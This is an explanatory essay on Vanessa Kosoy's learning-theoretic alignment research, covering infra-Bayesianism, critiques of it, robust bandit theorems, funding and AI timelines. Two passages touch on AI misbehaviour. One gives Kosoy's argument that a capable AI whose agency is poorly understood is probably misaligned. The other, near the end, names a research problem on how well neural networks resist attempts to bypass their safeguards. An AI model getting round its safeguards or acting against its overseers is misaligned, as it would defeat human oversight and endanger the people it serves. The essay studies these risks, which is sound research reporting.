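Gelb's first post came out in May 2025, nearly five years after the original, so everyone who considered entering the ALTER contest had to learn the theory from the old sequence or from one of the partial explanations.

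### Opinions from inside the field

One forum user asked Yudkowsky for his opinion, explaining that readers would ideally evaluate Kosoy's claims themselves but that very few seemed able to. Another asked whether anyone's full-time job was to read and understand the most promising formal work on alignment. A sceptic replied in the second user's thread that the search for formal proofs of safety was probably hopeless, and that the modestly promising ideas they knew of had not started out as mathematics.

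Christiano answered a question about Kosoy's agenda not long after the sequence appeared. He liked theorems about well-posed problems, but he did not expect to apply the algorithms from this work directly to alignment, partly because nobody had an adequate reward function to give them. He mostly hoped that researchers would learn something useful while solving the problems, which contained some of the real difficulties. He thought the work was probably less valuable than research he saw as more directly applicable, but not by a huge factor. He called his thoughts half-baked and said he did not know some of the work well.

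A reviewer on LessWrong called the sequence their favourite agent foundations work from 2020, adding, "I say this without actually understanding it". Habryka had been in much the same position. But the reviewer did understand the central idea, and had a sensible objection to how the theory used it. Removing realizability had not solved the problem of limited computing power, because an infra-Bayesian agent still has to operate over all possible hypotheses and find the worst case across everything they allow, which no physical agent can do.

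The most sustained criticism came from David Matolcsi, a MATS scholar who published "A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism" in February 2023. In a companion piece, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, he set aside most of the mathematics and compared what the two theories could each guarantee about an agent's performance in general environments. This was a fair test, because better guarantees were the main reason for developing infra-Bayesianism. It also came at an awkward time for the theory, since Kosoy had said in the discussion of the March 2022 job that she had only begun to work on learning algorithms. She had regret bounds for one simple class of problems, but she didn't publish that work until 2024.

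In April 2023 Matolcsi also argued that infra-Bayesianism leads naturally to the monotonicity principle, and that this was a problem. Kosoy later took a similar view, describing monotonicity as by far the biggest issue with physicalism. The page for her MATS track linked applicants to his critical review.

### What Kosoy counted as done

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* came out on 19 April 2023. Kosoy kept having to explain in private how the mathematics related to alignment, and people often took infra-Bayesianism to be the whole agenda. She set out five problems with AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, that a proper theory would have to solve:

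1. AIXI is uncomputable, while real agents have limited computing power.
2. AIXI does well on average over many imaginable worlds, but a learner should provably come to do well in the particular world it is in.
3. AIXI cares only about what it observes, but an agent can also care about things it never sees, such as how many people have malaria.
4. AIXI describes the world from its own viewpoint, as if that were a special place in the universe.
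5. A theory should also apply to imperfect agents, and tell an observer which systems are agents and what they want.

Infra-Bayesianism was an answer to part of the second problem, and physicalism to the fourth. An example from the post shows how much of the second problem remained even in a world with no traps. In it, an agent must type a password of 20 binary digits to earn a reward, and has to start again after each wrong attempt. The password contains only 20 bits of information, and an agent that knew it could enter it in 20 keystrokes, so by the usual standards of learning theory it should be easy to learn. But there are about a million possible passwords, so the agent needs around half a million attempts on average, and each extra digit doubles that number. No bound that grows moderately with the complexity of the world and the time needed to get around in it can hold here. Kosoy blamed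 the way theorists define such guarantees, since no agent could guess faster.

Her proposal for alignment itself, "Physicalist Superimitation", was at an earlier stage. It described an AI that would use the physicalist theory to reliably learn its user's values and act on them. In 2023 the proposal was still an informal model. Kosoy expected it to become a rigorous model with unrealistic assumptions, and then one that people could conceivably build if all other AI development stopped and they had a hundred years. The proposal depended on her unproved conjecture about agreement between physicalist agents. Kosoy also hadn't settled whether to model the user as a physicalist agent, which would mean explaining how human values could obey the monotonicity principle.

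She thought the project had progressed well for the hours invested and had met no obstacle that cast doubt on it as a whole, but that most of the work was still ahead. She signed off with "See you all in 2028!" and added the footnote "I hope..."

Two later reviewers of the post disagreed about its value if AI systems come to do much of the alignment research. One considered Kosoy's approach overrated compared with agendas that rely on such automation. The other considered it underrated, because somebody has to decide what the automated researchers should work on, and Kosoy had at least stated some problems precisely.

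The second reviewer has a point, provided that these are the right problems. Kosoy justified them by arguing that every fundamental question about agency matters for alignment. In her view, an AI that lacks some aspect of agency that people don't understand is probably too weak to protect humanity from other AIs. If it has that aspect, nobody knows how it works, and the AI is probably misaligned, because alignment is a small target. This is a strong argument for wanting a complete theory, but it makes nearly every gap in understanding disqualifying, so it gives little help in choosing which of the five problems to solve first if there isn't time for all of them.

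## University degrees, a laboratory and published theorems, 2024 to 2026

In May 2024, Kosoy's master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024), provided the regret bounds that were missing when Matolcsi reviewed infra-Bayesianism in 2023. It applied sets of probability distributions to repeated choice among options with uncertain rewards, one of the simplest problems in learning theory. She wrote it at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, advised by the learning theorist Shai Shalev-Shwartz. MIRI, Effective Ventures (a charity) and a university scholarship paid for the work.

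She is now a doctoral student at the Technion in Haifa, in the group of Shay Moran, who also works on learning theory. In her forum profile, Kosoy writes that her doctoral research and her research for CORAL and ALTER are "one and the same". In 2025 the Journal of Machine Learning Research published the thesis's main results, and the Conference on Learning Theory published a more general paper by Appel and Kosoy. Reviewers for both venues provided an outside check of the mathematics, which the LTFF did not have in 2020.

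### A very small laboratory

Kosoy is the research lead of CORAL, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory. She lists only herself and Appel as the team in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated appeal on the funding site Manifund. They had spent about $400,000 in the year before the appeal. The money came from the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a donor lottery, the LTFF and MIRI. The LTFF and MIRI paid Kosoy directly, so MIRI was still supporting her.

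ALTER had raised $316,900 from Lightspeed Grants for the same research on learning-theoretic AI, according to the EA Forum's *Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience*, which also reports that ALTER returned most of its FTX money. Another fundraising page, *LTER (Learning-Theoretic Employment and Resources) Project*, lists Kosoy as managing the research, Szűcs and Appel as employees, and ALTER's director, David Manheim, as running operations. The project was probably CORAL under another name, since the page for the *Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) Project* describes its purpose in the same words.

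On Manifund, Kosoy asked for about a year's funding for a third researcher. The new person would work on one of three topics: how learners can exploit the fact that the world is built from reusable parts, how agents can reason about their own reasoning, and how several learning agents can deal with one another. The appeal raised $0. The first likely cause of failure she listed was not finding a suitable researcher. She did find at least one more collaborator, Vinayak Pathak, who co-authored an October 2026 paper with her and listed CORAL as his affiliation.

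### Robust bandits

In an ordinary bandit problem, each option, or "arm", has a fixed but unknown distribution of rewards, as a slot machine does. Kosoy's thesis drops the fixed distribution. She first called the result an imprecise bandit and later a robust bandit. An adversary secretly picks a true hypothesis *h* from a known class, and each round then goes like this:

1. The learner picks an arm *x*.
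2. The adversary picks any distribution that *h* allows for that arm.
3. The learner sees an outcome drawn from this distribution and collects the reward.

The value of an arm is the lowest average reward that *h* allows for it, and *V* is the value of the best arm. After *T* rounds, the learner's regret is *TV* minus its expected total reward. Regret therefore compares the learner with someone who knows the hypothesis but not what the adversary will do.

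Suppose a courier chooses between the motorway and the back streets every morning. Under the true hypothesis, the chance of arriving on time is between 0.5 and 0.9 by motorway and between 0.6 and 0.7 by the back streets, and it can change from day to day within these ranges for any reason. The back streets have the higher minimum, 0.6, so the benchmark over 1,000 mornings is 600 on-time arrivals.

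This benchmark is undemanding when the hypothesis class is poor. If the motorway happens to run at 0.9 all year, a courier who never uses it has no regret and still arrives late far too often. A richer class can raise the benchmark, because several hypotheses can be true of the same world and a good learner has low regret against all of them. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that such a learner does about as well as the most optimistic true hypothesis guarantees. If the class also contains "the motorway is on time at least 85% of the time", and this is true as well, the courier has to get close to 0.85.

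A more common approach to unrealizable problems is agnostic learning, which assumes nothing about the world and compares the learner with the best strategy from a given list. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) argue that this rarely works outside simple prediction. In bandit problems the regret grows with the square root of the number of strategies, so it becomes too large when the list is long, and for infinite lists there are impossibility results. Appel and Kosoy add that in some problems with several steps, regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the number of steps, which their worst-case benchmark avoids.

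In the thesis, Kosoy proved a regret bound of order √*T* for a large class of robust bandits in which linear equations relate the average outcome to the arm. For example, a hypothesis might specify how the total harvest from two fields depends on the fertilizer, but not how the harvest divides between the fields. If one field's crop sells for less, the farmer's guaranteed income is the amount earned when that field produces as much of the harvest as possible. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the bound is 1,000, or an average loss of 0.001 per round. No learner can improve on the √*T* rate for this class, because the class includes ordinary linear bandits, for which that rate is already the best possible.

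Appel and Kosoy extended this to a much broader class of decisions in April 2025. One of their examples is a household robot that can predict how objects move but can only give a range of things people might do. They adapted the decision-estimation coefficient, a measure of how hard a class of problems is to learn. The idea is that an agent should choose actions that either earn high reward or give it information, so any hypothesis that would look almost the same as its current beliefs under those actions should also give it little regret. When hypotheses are sets of distributions, this comparison is asymmetric. A vague hypothesis can match a precise one, because it allows everything the precise one allows, but not the reverse.

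Their upper and lower bounds don't match, but they are close enough to determine which classes are learnable with regret that grows like *T* raised to some power below 1. For linear robust bandits, the new bound is proportional to the number of parameters in the hypothesis class, while the bound in the thesis was proportional to the square of that number. With 100 parameters, that factor falls from 10,000 to 100.

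They also covered reinforcement learning in episodes. With *S* states, *A* actions, *H* steps per episode and *T* episodes, their bound is of order *H*√(*S*³*AT*), compared with an earlier *H*²(*SAT*²)^(1/3). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller only when *T* exceeds *S*⁷*A*/*H*⁶, which is a billion episodes for 100 states, 10 actions and 10 steps. The environment also resets in every episode, an assumption that Kosoy's 2019 work on traps was meant to avoid.

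"Ambiguous Online Learning", which Kosoy announced in June 2025, applies the same idea to predicting instead of choosing. The learner may give several labels instead of one. Kosoy and Pathak credit Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David with a similar framework, in which each hypothesis permits a set of labels for every item and the learner has to guess any one of them. That framework is close to a robust bandit with prediction in place of action. Their work suggests that learning theorists can find these questions natural without caring about infra-Bayesianism.

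### What a computer can do

Kosoy and Pathak showed that, in one case, a computer could run the algorithms in a reasonable time, which none of the earlier papers had shown. In that case, the arms form a ball, the outcomes form another ball, and both the reward and the hypothesis's constraints are linear.

Their simpler method keeps a region of arms and average outcomes that the evidence has shown to be possible. The learner first tries any arm with no outcomes in the region. Otherwise, it picks the arm whose worst outcome in the region is best, plays it for *n* rounds and averages the results. If the average falls outside the region, the learner enlarges the region to include it. The region starts out small, so arms look better than they are, and an average worse than the learner expected always enlarges the region. The learner is thus pessimistic about what the adversary will do within the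 region but optimistic about the region's size.

For a million rounds, the best block length *n* is about 10,000, which gives 100 blocks. The average over a block is off by roughly 1/√*n*, or 0.01, so a normal block adds about 100 to the regret, and all of them together add about 10,000. A block that enlarges the region can add up to 10,000, but there are few of these because their number grows only like log *n*. Overall regret is of order *T*^(2/3), or 10,000, which is ten times √*T*.

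The better method considers all outcomes, with a penalty for those outside the region, and recomputes the average after every round. As soon as the evidence against the current region is strong enough, the learner updates the region and chooses again, without waiting for a block to end. This reduces the regret to about √*T*, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Kosoy and Pathak disclose that they proved the *T*^(2/3) bound and the hardness results mostly themselves, after months of brainstorming with OpenAI's models. They then gave GPT-6 Astra their accumulated notes, and it improved the bound to √*T*. They also drafted the appendix proofs with AI over many rounds of feedback. They don't say how long Astra took or how many attempts failed.

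The hardness results show how narrow the tractable case is. If the outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball, the problem becomes NP-hard, so no fast algorithm exists unless P = NP. A simplex is the natural shape for the probabilities of a finite list of outcomes, such as the faces of a die. The problem also becomes hard if the arms form a general polytope, or if the constraints are slightly more complicated than in the thesis. In each of these cases, even a learner that knows the true hypothesis can't find the best arm quickly. Kosoy and Pathak also built an example where finding the best arm is easy but learning is still hard.

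NP-hardness concerns a problem's worst instances, and the instances that arise in practice may have structure that makes them easier. But Kosoy's programme is meant to provide guarantees, so someone would have to identify that structure and prove that it helps.

Kosoy and Pathak call their work "a small step" towards the efficient learners that alignment may need. That seems about right, because a bandit problem has no traps and no human user whose values the learner must work out. It has no traps because no choice of arm changes what the hypothesis guarantees in the next round. The work's contribution to alignment is an algorithm that a computer could run for one piece of the second problem on Kosoy's 2023 list.

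### Is there time for theory?

MIRI had by then turned to policy work because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Kosoy was less pessimistic about the time available. When Petillo interviewed her in late 2023, she estimated that multiple decades remained. In 2025 she thought it more likely than not that there were more than 15 years left, and she doubted that any method could make much difference in two years.

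By late 2026 the longer estimates had become hard to rely on. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, up from about 15%. If such automation ends the time for theory, the longer estimates are compatible with this one only if the chance of it happening between 2029 and 2040 is about 20% or less. This is possible, but would require progress to stall just after a period of very fast growth.

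In an older note in *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, Kosoy suggested how such a stall could happen. She wrote that an AI trained to imitate people might get close to human intelligence while lacking some ingredient of it, because a human mind is easier to learn than the whole world. Progress could then stop near the human level until someone supplied the missing part. She allowed for some superhuman performance, for instance from running the imitation faster. But AI systems no longer learn only by imitation, and in 2026 they settled mathematical problems that people had failed to solve. This is evidence against a long plateau, though it doesn't rule one out.

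Policy and theory are also less opposed than MIRI's turn might suggest. Kosoy has written that she supports campaigning for a pause in AI development. When asked what evidence would convince her that an AI was aligned, she said it would take a lot of detailed mathematical theory, with its assumptions validated by experiments and other sciences. On this view, a pause would give researchers time to develop the theory, and nobody would know when to end the pause without it. Her work therefore depends on the campaign for a pause succeeding, unless AI progress slows down by itself.

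The alternative is to do the theory faster. Resolution, a new nonprofit for alignment research, said at its launch in 2026 that superintelligence might arrive within a few years and that AI could speed up theory especially, because proofs filter out false progress better than experiments do. Its founders also warned that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that current models are worse at it than the best researchers. The robust bandits paper is consistent with both remarks, since Kosoy had defined the problem years earlier and a model improved a bound on it. This is only one case, however, and the question was well posed and a proof of a weaker bound already existed. Physicalist Superimitation was still an informal model in 2023, so it gives AI much less to start from.

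### New money for theory

The LTFF has closed, but much larger funders have taken an interest in alignment theory, and some of them in Kosoy's questions.

*Learning Theory*, a list of research problems from the UK's AI Security Institute, cites Kosoy's work repeatedly and recommends her paper with Appel on physicalism. One problem is to find an algorithm whose average loss shrinks to zero even when the world contains traps and lies outside the hypothesis class. The institute suggests password-guessing games as the test. Solving this problem would connect the two halves of her work, the 2019 theorem on traps and the later bounds for robust bandits. Another problem is whether infra-Bayesian learners settle into an equilibrium when they repeatedly play against changing opponents. A third, far from anything she has proved, is whether a measure from "Ambiguous Online Learning" can predict how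 well a neural network resists attempts to bypass its safeguards.

The institute's Alignment Project offered grants of up to £1 million, and sometimes more, for work of this kind. According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the fund exceeds £27 million, including about £5.6 million from OpenAI. Being on the list of problems did not in itself bring a grant, and Kosoy did not name the institute among CORAL's funders.

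Members of the team that ran the Alignment Project then helped to found Resolution, which launched as Sequent. In July 2026 Resolution announced a $160 million commitment from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, 400 times the annual cost Kosoy reported for running CORAL. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) quoted Coefficient Giving's chief executive as calling it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* breaks the sum down into $108 million outright and $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs.

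Resolution is interested in agent foundations, among other areas, but its founders want to apply ideas from such long-term programmes to today's language models. Kosoy wants a theory of agents first, and doesn't usually regard making language-model agents safer as a viable route to alignment. CORAL might still benefit, since Resolution has a small budget for grants to outside researchers, and Coefficient Giving and ARIA already paid for the robust bandits paper.

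Competition for people may matter more to CORAL than the money. Resolution hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, and its founders admit that this could worsen the shortage of experienced researchers. They don't plan to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring, which leaves that work to others. Kosoy was already doing some of it, and in January 2026 she advertised for mentees through PIBBSS, another research programme.
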